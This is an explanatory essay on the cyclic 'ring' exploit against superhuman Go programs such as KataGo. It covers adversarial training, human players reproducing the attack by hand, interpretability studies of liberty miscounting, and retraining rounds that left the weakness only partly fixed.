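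The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice, who would have no chance against a professional, beats the adversary. This version of KataGo never played an official match against professionals, but bots on KGS that used a slightly older network, without any search, ranked between 31st and 35th on the server, among some of Europe's best players. Such rankings are imprecise, since people play less seriously online and some cheat. According to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, an unexpected early move surprised Shin Jin-seo in the first game of the Seoul match, which he lost to a newer KataGo despite his handicap stones.

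The games against people were not an entirely fair test of the adversary, because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo playing without search, and many of those predictions must have been wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary often fails even against other versions of KataGo. Nobody trained an adversary against a person to test this, and such a program might well find weaknesses in human play too. But the games show that the cyclic adversary is not a strong Go player in general.

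The attackers used a lot of computation relative to KataGo's own training, as one commenter on the February 2023 explainer stressed, but the program they produced loses to novices and beats KataGo with a single plan. The plan does not depend on reading far ahead, since the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits per move and more visits did not help.

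## People repeat the ring exploit by hand

A human player should be able to carry out a plan that needs little reading ahead. Kellin Pelrine studied the records of the adversary's games and then used the same plan without a computer's help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo with no connection to the research team. It was the strongest bot then available on KGS, the online server where the public also played the adversary. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. In separate games he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a level of search at which even top professionals normally lose.

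Fifteen games is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true winning rate starts at about 68 per cent. But in ordinary play, someone of his level would expect to win hardly any of them. The nine-stone game is the most surprising result. A professional given nine extra stones would beat practically anyone, but a top KataGo bot with that advantage lost to an amateur.

### How strong Pelrine is

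Some accounts call Pelrine an amateur and others an expert, and both are right, because an amateur in Go is anyone without a professional rank, however strong. The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cites his American rating record as evidence that he was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, and compares this to an international master in chess. A 6-dan rank is near the top of the amateur scale.

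According to the explainer, most readers probably could not beat KataGo this way, but the method should be reliable for anyone with good basic skills. Players need those skills mainly to fight around the ring and to keep the rest of the board close enough that one capture decides the game. A novice can beat the adversary but may not be able to beat KataGo as the adversary does.

### The plan and four games

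Pelrine begins with a small group and lets KataGo surround it, or lures KataGo into doing so. KataGo's surrounding stones link up to form the ring. He then surrounds the ring from outside and secures the capture before KataGo defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

According to the explainer, the inner group should have just enough room to make two eyes. KataGo then cannot capture it, so to survive, the ring has to make two eyes, break out or capture some of the stones around it. The outer stones don't need eyes as long as they keep the ring in. The author advises the attacker to keep filling the ring's liberties even though an ordinary count may suggest that the race is lost, because KataGo will usually play elsewhere, often with the small, slack moves that such programs choose when they are far ahead. The attacker has to answer some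 of its threats but can ignore many of them.

In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move, so completing the ring was not KataGo's mistake. He had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 none of Black's stones in that part of the board could escape, and KataGo resigned.

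Against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move at move 95 to try to surround the ring. He had surrounded it by move 156, although Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the groups around them. It didn't, and resigned at move 199. In one of the even games against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer be saved, and Pelrine captured it at move 237.

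The nine-stone game began with the bot's handicap stones already around the area where Pelrine wanted his inner group, which made the first step slightly harder. He had surrounded the ring by move 141, but his own wall had many gaps. Wang and colleagues judge that the bot could easily have made two eyes inside the wall or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227. Superior reading does not explain Pelrine's wins, because in at least two of these games his opponent failed to save its ring when it still could have after being surrounded.

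The Financial Times reported his wins in February 2023, and other newspapers retold the story, sometimes incorrectly. *Human Imagination*, in Asia Business Daily, says that Pelrine found the weakness by making the AI play against itself, and then confused it with absurd moves that no professional would play. But the adversary found the weakness, not Pelrine. The article also wrongly suggests that KataGo learned from professionals' games.

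### Other Go programs have the same weakness

The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, far less than against KataGo. One commenter on the explainer concluded that only KataGo had the problem, but withdrew the point after Tony Wang replied for the research team.

Wang used ratings to argue that ordinary skill cannot account for the adversary's wins. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of their games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the top 250. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are stronger than any person, so winning that often against them should take at least a top professional. Yet the adversary loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. Its wins against the programs came from capturing a ring. The small number of games hardly affects the argument, because even if the adversary's true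 win rate against ELF OpenGo were only a little over 1 per cent, the bottom of the 95 per cent interval, that would still be far too high for a player ranked around 17 kyu.

In these games, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 search steps per move and Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was searching even more deeply, perhaps because he could respond to its actual moves, while the adversary was still predicting KataGo's. Wang and colleagues do not report how many games he needed.

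David Wu, KataGo's author, tested for the weakness more directly by setting up positions by hand and checking how the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, evaluated them. All three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo does. He thought the adversary's lower win rates had more to do with its having trained only against KataGo than with any difference in how well the programs judged rings.

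Wang also pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs, misjudge ring positions as well. The person who posted it seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand while giving them nine stones. By the time the paper came out in 2023, people had used the attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. These programs came from different developers and separate training runs, so an accident in KataGo's training cannot fully explain the weakness.

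### What a person's wins add

Players had found weak spots in Go programs before. After a bot lost a game, for example, someone could try to win again by repeating the same moves, but success would show only that the bot goes wrong in that one sequence. According to Wang, the ring attack was the first to beat top programs consistently, even when they searched deeply, without relying on a repeated sequence. Pelrine won against different programs and with different numbers of handicap stones, and the positions differed from game to game, so his wins could not have depended on one exact arrangement of stones.

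The adversary's own wins did not rule out that its stones formed some intricate pattern that misled the network for reasons no person could see. Pelrine, unlike the adversary, could not see the bot's network output, and he had far fewer games to learn from, so whatever he learned from the records had to be simple enough for a person to notice, remember and explain. Since it worked, the weakness must be a general pattern that can be described in ordinary Go terms as a ring around a stable group, with enemy stones closing in from outside. We cannot tell from his games which part of that pattern causes the mistake, because every part was present each time.

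People also argued about who deserved the credit. One commenter thought it misleading to say that people had beaten KataGo when another program had found the plan, using a great deal of computation. The explainer's author answered that if he prepared for a game against Magnus Carlsen with a computer, and it found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings, the win would still be his. He seems right about who won, but the commenter had a point about who found the plan. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program did.

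### Shin Jin-seo beats KataGo with two extra stones

KataGo is hard to beat by ordinary play. Even with two handicap stones in every game, Shin Jin-seo beat it only 2–1 in July 2026. He resigned the first game, then won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

In the second game Shin opened with Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence that Go programs handled badly until their developers added specific countermeasures. Shin used it because it fills a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报. KataGo fought back in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that he thought at one point that he would lose. In the third game he began an attack at move 80, built up a large area from the top edge into the centre and turned it into territory. For the rest of the game he played safely and kept recounting the score, according to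 观察者网.

Shin won both games by less than his two-stone head start, which is estimated to be worth 17 to 18.5 points. KataGo therefore gained roughly 13 points on him in the second game and about 7 in the third. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between them, because a player who is ahead will sensibly give up a few points for safety. Still, the scores give no reason to think Shin would have won an even game.

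The handicap amounted to one extra move at the start, since Black goes first in an even game anyway. At this level, an extra move on an empty board is a large advantage, though the game designer Frank Lantz calls it slight in *go lives*. Shin's wins were still a real achievement, because KataGo had previously dominated professionals who received two stones, and before the match most people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success.

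Many headlines left out the handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) said that Shin was the first human to break through KataGo's wall, and mentioned the two stones only in the summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September, opens by calling him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had done that more than three years earlier, without a handicap in his favour, so Shin's win was only the first by a professional in an official game.

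Pelrine, a weaker player than Shin, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and won. Shin received a two-stone handicap and still lost one game in three. They played different versions of the program, but that alone cannot come close to explaining a difference of eleven stones, which comes from Pelrine's use of the ring exploit.

羊城晚报 also reports that when a program like KataGo leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, people assume it has already found an answer to any attack, so they tend to avoid the fight. This assumption is usually sensible, but it is wrong with a ring, because KataGo may leave the group alone until it is too late to save it. Such deference may be one reason strong players missed the weakness for so long.

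### Ke Jie on playing dumb

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017. In a livestream in August 2026, he said that people could now beat the best programs by playing dumb. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that researchers had set a very weak AI against strong ones, and people then found that they could copy it. They play messy moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses control of the game. Some players can win this way even after giving the program nine stones. Ke stressed that this was a bug and not a matter of real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

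He did not mention rings, at least in the remarks reported, but he almost certainly meant the ring exploit. The weak program, the people who copied it and the nine stones all match that exploit's history. The passing exploit does not fit, because it stops working once KataGo searches even a little. He was not describing Shin's method either, since Shin received stones and played sound moves.

His summary makes the exploit sound easier than it is. Programs that played at random won no games against KataGo once it had the rule against early passing, so messy moves are not enough. A person has to build a particular structure and keep the rest of the game close. Ke also did not say which program or version he meant. KataGo began training on ring positions in December 2022, so a method that worked in early 2023 may fail against newer networks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since Leela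 Zero copied the design of AlphaGo's successor and misjudges rings. But DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the 2017 match and never released it, so players cannot try the exploit on it.

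## What the program misjudges about a ring of stones

Pelrine's wins don't show which part of the ring pattern misleads the program. KataGo might, for example, overrate any group that surrounds a living one, whether or not the surrounding stones link up. To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues used minimal pairs, positions that differ by only a stone or two. KataGo's stones form a closed ring in one position, and the ring has a gap in the other.

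### The same position with and without the ring

The researchers set up the first pair by hand, using a simple position with few possible moves, and broke the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. The swap did not change the score, the liberties of any group, the best next moves, or which groups were alive or dead. The second pair came from a game that one of the researchers had played against KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone opened the ring and altered the score by at most one point, which did not affect who was winning. In both pairs the ring was doomed with or without the gap. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, running without search, evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

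David Wu had made similar edits, which he described in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He broke the ring with a cross-cut, a spot where the two colours meet diagonally so that the ring no longer connects but the inner group still cannot get out. This consistently removed the misjudgement. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. KataGo therefore does not simply overrate groups that surround living ones.

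In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested their own Go program on another pair of positions, using an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program's estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. At 2,048 visits the program also evaluated the position with the ring correctly, giving White a 6.5 per cent chance.

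These minimal pairs are much better evidence of a missing concept than a lost game. A program that loses a game may have misread a fight or met an opponent that predicted its moves, but testing a minimal pair requires no further play. The two positions deserve the same evaluation, so a program that rates one as won and the other as lost must be wrong about one of them, and the ring is the only plausible cause of the error.

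There are only a few of these pairs, and people who already suspected rings chose them. The pairs show that a ring can cause the mistake, but the adversary's many hundreds of wins are better evidence of how often rings cause it.

The pairs also help identify KataGo's error. KataGo responds to the difference between the two positions, but it evaluates the group as safe because of that difference, which has no bearing on safety. It therefore fails to distinguish large rings that are safe from those that can be captured.

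### Where the ring shows up inside the network

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked processes a position in about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers compared the activations across nine successive versions of the network: the one they had attacked, four older and four newer. The two newest had trained on ring positions.

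On the ring from the human game, the nine versions had similar activations up to about layer 11. The newest version then began to diverge from the others, markedly at around layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel, both retrained versions separated from the rest after layer 21. Versions separated only by ordinary training differed much less. This suggests that the misjudgement arises in the second half of the network and that the early layers are largely sound.

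In layer 26, two or three channels differed between the attacked network and the newest one across the entire board, not just near the ring. The clearest were M4 and K15, named for their positions in the researchers' diagrams. The team then compared each ring with a broken version of it, using only the attacked network. The same channels stood out for both the ring from the human game and the one set up by hand.

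Two more comparisons tested what these channels respond to. In a third pair, based on one of the adversary's games, the ring was alive and KataGo was winning. Moving one stone by one point left the ring unfinished, and M4 and K15 changed again, but less strongly. In the last pair, a control, the ring already had a gap, and the researchers moved a stone that affected neither the ring nor the state of the game. M4 and K15 did nothing unusual, so they were not just reacting to any small change on the board.

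The same few channels thus respond to the closing of a ring and to the training meant to correct KataGo's judgement of rings, but this is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks begin to diverge before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may only pass on an error from an earlier layer. The team did not change the two channels directly and observe the effect on the evaluation, which could settle the matter.

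### Whether the network represents the ring

According to Tseng and colleagues, the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn. Taken literally, this conflicts with the minimal pairs. If nothing in the network depended on whether the ring was closed, it would correctly evaluate both positions the same way. KataGo's network does detect the closed ring, but it evaluates the position wrongly as a result.

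However, "registers" may mean very little here. If closing the ring merely makes some internal count of liberties too high, activations would change even though no part of the network identified the shape as a ring. The weaker response to the living ring fits this idea, since a ring detector should respond to any closed ring. Wang and colleagues explain the weaker response by suggesting that a false signal of safety matters less for a group that is already safe. But KataGo could still have completed the unfinished ring in that pair, which confounds the comparison. In other games, Pelrine suspected that the network treats a ring with one stone missing as if it were closed.

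Tseng's group is right if they mean that the network lacks a representation of the ring that it can use to correct its judgement. A person can judge these positions without noticing the ring, by finding the empty points next to the group of stones and counting each one once. But a network whose counting method fails on rings would have to detect the ring to know that its count needs correcting.

### Counting the same liberties again

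Wu hypothesises that the program misjudges the ring because its network counts the ring's liberties several times. KataGo's convolutional layers combine only neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty passes through them from stone to stone, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. A simple way to count a long group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count it receives from the east and pass the sum west, with the same process running in the other direction. This gives the right total if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts return to stones that have already added to them, so the same liberties are counted again.

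A toy model, far simpler than anything inside KataGo, illustrates the idea. Eight stones sit in a ring, and each has one liberty. In every round, each stone sends each neighbour its own liberty plus the number the other neighbour sent it in the previous round. A stone's count is its own liberty plus the latest number from each neighbour.

| Rounds | End stone of a line | Fourth stone of a line | Any stone in a ring |
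|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 21 |

On the line, the numbers stop growing once they have arrived from both ends, and every stone settles at 8. The ring has no ends. After $t$ rounds each stone has received $t$ from either side, so its count is

$$1 + 2t$$

This count passes the true total in the fourth round, when the reports from both directions include the stone on the far side, and reaches 21 after ten rounds. In a race against a group with ten liberties, a ring with eight loses even if its owner moves first. A ring with 21 would win easily, and its owner could safely play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

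A real ring of eight stones would be too small to cause trouble. Wu explains that a few layers are enough to recognise a small ring as a shape, and that training contains plenty of small rings. Large rings cause trouble because information needs many layers to travel round them. This is at least consistent with the activation study, in which the differences grew late in the network.

In a later comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu contrasts two rules the network could have learned. The correct one counts each empty point next to the group once. The other adds up the liberties from stone to stone without turning back, and subtracts something when one empty point touches the group on several sides. The correct rule is more elegant, but it has to keep track of which points it has already visited. Programmers who leave out that record make the same mistake, and their code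 works on trees but fails on loops. Since the two rules rarely disagree in ordinary games, training does little to favor the correct one, which takes more computation.

KataGo's input marks groups with up to three liberties, but the network has to count larger numbers itself. The ring's capture often becomes unavoidable while it still has more than three liberties. Yet KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, after the input has already marked the ring as short of liberties. Either the network has not learned to rely on those marks over its own count, or miscounting does not fully explain the error.

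The explainer's author also doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. This is convincing evidence that the ring triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the cause is counting, because a network could misjudge rings for some other reason and produce the same pattern. Wu was over 70 per cent confident that his account is roughly right, and acknowledged having no direct confirmation.

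*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict from a network's activations whether a Go term such as "eye" or "ladder" applies to a position. A similar probe could look for a liberty count and check whether it is too high on rings. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, leaves open what counting mechanism could explain the ring attack. Haoxing Du, who worked on that network, said in the explainer's comments that a group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far.

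More recent work of this kind has focused on chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) relies partly on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations recorded on one position into the network while it processes another. The minimal pairs suit this method. If copying channels M4 and K15 from the broken ring corrected the evaluation of the closed one, those channels would be carrying the mistake. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activations down into separate features, such as captures or the squares a piece attacks, and reports three chess players' ratings of how consistent the features were. There seems to be no comparable study of rings in Go.

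### A Go program without convolutions

Wu attributes much of the weakness to convolutions, and as far as anyone could tell, all the Go programs known to have it in 2023 used them. He said at the time that he had no idea whether a different design would do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It divides the board into patches of two points by two, and each patch can draw information from every other patch within a single layer, so information about a distant liberty no longer has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

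The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and self-play method, but replaced the convolutional part in between. The new program learned only from its own games, so it could not pick up the weakness by copying a convolutional program. They started with a four-layer network, then moved to eight layers and then sixteen, first training each larger network on games played by the smaller ones.

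The result was slower to train than KataGo and weaker for the same amount of computation, but it played at the level of the best humans. At 32,768 visits its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest rating any person had reached. It climbed to ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that the program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points and Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, by 4. Li had won their first game after the program misplayed the Flying Dagger opening, and agreed to avoid that opening in the second.

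The program still lost rings of stones. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, where the program's estimated rating is above any human's. Pelrine also beat it by hand at that number of visits, and found this easier than attacking the newer versions of KataGo.

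Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program with the same settings to check whether the retrained adversary was exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The convolutional program was also highly vulnerable to that adversary. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the transformer reached a higher level of play before the weakness appeared.

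Adding a few layers to the transformer's sixteen seems unlikely to help. If sixteen were too few to take in a whole board, the program should have coped much better on small boards, where there is less to take in. But the adversary won by the ring attack on boards as small as 13×13, and the program that gave White 79.9 per cent on the 11×11 board was this same transformer. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

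The experiment shows that a Go program can have the weakness without convolutions. Tseng and colleagues go further and conclude that convolutions are not the cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong summary of the research, had suspected convolutions but accepted that he seemed to have been wrong. But convolutions may still make the problem worse, and KataGo may still count liberties twice. The transformer could have learned a similar running total, even though its design did not favor one, or it could misjudge rings for a different reason.

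### Self-play and rare positions

After ruling out convolutions, Tseng and colleagues are left with two possible causes, AlphaZero-style self-play and deep learning in general, and they think self-play is more likely. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that neither side tests.

Results from networks trained without self-play complicate this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, while the other had transformer layers among the convolutions. On 24 of the ring adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70.44 per cent of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against the mixed one. The mixed network's average squared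 error in judging rings was also lower, at 1.07 compared with 2.58.

The design of the network therefore seems to affect how badly it misjudges rings. The convolutional network did very poorly without any self-play, so self-play cannot be necessary for the weakness. But neither network was tested nearly as well as KataGo, so some of their mistakes may have come from weaker play in general.

In his reply under *Beyond the Board*, Wu emphasizes that large rings in danger hardly ever occur in self-play or human games. Fights around a ring vary enormously. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's owner may be racing to capture stones outside it or trying to make eyes for it. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them decently. Wu thinks too little of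 this learning carries over to rings, so the network would also need many examples of ring fights, which ordinary training does not supply.

The rarity of rings in training would explain why the convolutional programs, the transformer and the networks trained on human games all misjudge them. Neither convolutions nor self-play alone can explain all three. Rarity also fits the fact that KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months of those positions being added to its training. But it cannot be the whole cause, because people rarely see large rings either, and a beginner who can count liberties on ordinary groups can count them on a ring the first time one appears.

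## Attempts to train the weakness away

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because it rarely encounters them, training on more of them should help, so retraining tests whether the program can acquire the concept it lacks. A player who has learned why a ring is short of liberties can apply the lesson to a larger ring, or to one with a different group inside, but a program that has only learned to recognise certain shapes will fail again as soon as an attacker changes the shape.

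### Ring positions in self-play

David Wu began the retraining in December 2022. He wrote ring positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and started about 0.08 per cent of self-play games from them. If one side then captured a ring that the network had rated as safe, training could use the result to correct the rating. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent, according to Tseng and colleagues. He already used the same method for other blind spots. In late 2023 about 14 per cent of self-play games started from unusual positions, including the Flying Dagger opening.

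FAR AI reports that a network from May 2023, after five months of training to remove the weakness, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary even without search. But when Wang's team trained the adversary further against that same network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng's team then attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much ring training as the May network. Their new adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. It put nearly the same group inside the ring every time, with a distinctive double cut, whereas the original adversary varied its shapes. The researchers suspect that retraining had left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to specialise.

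In February 2024 Wu added positions from the double-cut attack to KataGo's training. By May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, a faster decline than when he first added ring positions in 2022. Tseng's team responded with another adversary, which built a bigger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, a thousand times as many as they estimate the network needs to be superhuman.

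| Program under attack | Ring training | Attack | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attack's share of victim's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | Original ring | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | Original adversary, trained further | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | Double cut | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | Big ring | 75% | 56% | 9% |

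The last column includes all the training behind each adversary, even the training it inherited from earlier ones. The first figure is lower than Wang's 14 per cent because Tseng's group gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attacks in the table differ too much to show that KataGo was getting worse. The big-ring adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, more than the double-cut adversary did, although only the double-cut adversary had trained against that network. The double-cut attack may have been a poor choice of ring that its adversary could not easily improve on.

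### KataGo gives away two stones

One of the attacks on the December 2023 network does not involve a ring. To encourage a new kind of attack, Tseng's group started this adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned the ring attack. They call the result the gift attack because KataGo gives the adversary two stones for no good reason. The adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, after about 6 per cent as much training as KataGo.

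The trick depends on positional superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Its simplest form needs three points in a row at the edge of one of the adversary's dead groups. The adversary's stones enclose the left point, KataGo's stones surround the right one, and a single KataGo stone sits in the middle.

| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | KataGo | empty |
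| KataGo plays on the left | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays on the right and captures two stones | empty | empty | adversary |
| KataGo recaptures by playing in the middle | empty | KataGo | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary fills the middle point, which makes the left point an eye. If the adversary's group already had one eye, it now has two and comes back to life. KataGo could have prevented this by playing on the right at the start, which connects its stone to the others. The gift would have been pointless even without the rule, since a recapture only restores the position that KataGo started from.

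In a game that FAR AI describes, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and did so repeatedly over the following moves. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so offering two stones there again would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo did this at move 344, and the adversary captured the two stones and completed its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be winning, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

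Wu examined the network's output in these positions and reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the policy and value networks both have a blind spot two or three moves deep. Their predictions stay the same when he changes the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, and similar shapes arise fairly often in ordinary games where the moves came in a different order and the gift does no harm.

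KataGo's input marks moves that the repetition rule forbids, but only for the current board, and when KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. A search that follows the sequence for a few moves will find the ban, which would explain why the attack quickly becomes less effective once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Like the passing exploit, the gift attack depends on a rule that seldom matters and can be stopped by search, though it still works when KataGo is playing at a superhuman level.

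Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, so ring training did not create this weakness. Adding examples to the training data stopped the attack that exploited it. The gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Pelrine against the retrained network

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier Go programs with the original ring attack, studied the new attacks and tried them against the December 2023 network, again without a computer's help.

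He could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. Setting up the shapes was easy, and he prepared three in one game so that at least one would work. Keeping the score close enough for a gift to change the result was harder. At 256 and 512 visits he again built the shapes, but KataGo never made the gift. According to FAR AI, the gift has to look valuable enough for KataGo to play it, but not so interesting that the search continues a few moves further and finds the refutation. A person cannot easily tune the value of moves across the whole board that finely.

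The double-cut attack gave him the most trouble, and he failed more than 20 times before he won a game at 512 visits. In the failed attempts KataGo had usually responded to the danger in time, so he disguised the last threat. At move 277 he threatened to cut off the ring's tail, a large capture that would have been natural in any game, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo avoided the obvious connection, which would have lost everything, and let him take the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere and lost. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits on the critical move, it made the same mistake.

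The big ring was much easier. Pelrine won on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for its ring, which was odd when there were still points to take elsewhere, unless it had detected some danger. Yet it then let him wall the ring in. At move 232 it could have forced a seki between the ring and one of the surrounding groups, which would have given it enough time to capture another of those groups. It didn't, and he captured the ring at move 253.

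The retraining made KataGo harder for a person to beat. Before it, Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot. Afterward, he lost more than 20 games while trying one of the new attacks, but he was able to win again by using the same idea with a bigger ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions were a tiny part of KataGo's training, and he chose them by hand. Tseng's group tried a more intensive method, training the network that Wang's team had originally attacked over nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved network. This method takes more games than starting from well-chosen positions, but it doesn't require anyone to know which positions matter.

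The victim learned each defence quickly. Over the nine rounds, its training took the equivalent of 282 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 5,114 days for the adversaries. In the second to fifth rounds, it needed only 8 to 16 days to adjust to an adversary that had taken hundreds of days to train. With 256 visits per move, it soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each one. But it seldom reached 100 per cent, even though the adversaries played very badly apart from their one trick.

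The final victim beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds, but the ninth adversary, which had trained for longer than most of the others, beat it in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The treatment also weakened the network's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the untreated network won 66 per cent of its games against the treated one, though both remained far stronger than any person.

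Every adversary in the series captured a ring, and they differed mostly in the group they placed inside it. One built a very large inner group, while several later ones made small groups or groups that involved ko fights. The ninth settled on a compact diamond of four stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. Tseng and colleagues say these variations make no real difference to a human player, and someone who knew how to beat one adversary would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

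The team also trained new adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. One started from the same pre-ring version as the gift adversary, yet it also ended up using a ring. It was trained with only about 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final victim, and it won 81 per cent of games against that victim at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

This adversary gets KataGo to build its ring partly from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. In a game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes, the adversary surrounded the ring, left many of its own stones in atari, and then threatened to split the joints. KataGo connected at moves 218 and 220, using up liberties of its own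 ring each time. At move 222 it connected again, filling the last safe liberty, and the adversary captured the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones in atari.

### Particular shapes or the idea of a ring

One interpretation of these results is that the program learned particular shapes but not the idea of a ring. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* compared retraining to squeezing a balloon, since it only moves the weakness elsewhere. The big-ring attack is the best evidence for this interpretation. After adapting to the May 2023 network, the original adversary needed only 293 more days of V100 time to beat a network that had trained on rings for 1.4 years. KataGo itself had used more than 41,000 days of V100 time by then.

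The ninth adversary from the iterated training also beat the December 2023 network in 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, though it had never played that network in training. The network had learned from Wu's positions and the final victim from games against adversaries, yet the same attack worked on both. If training had left each program with only its own scattered gaps, an attack on one should rarely have worked on the other.

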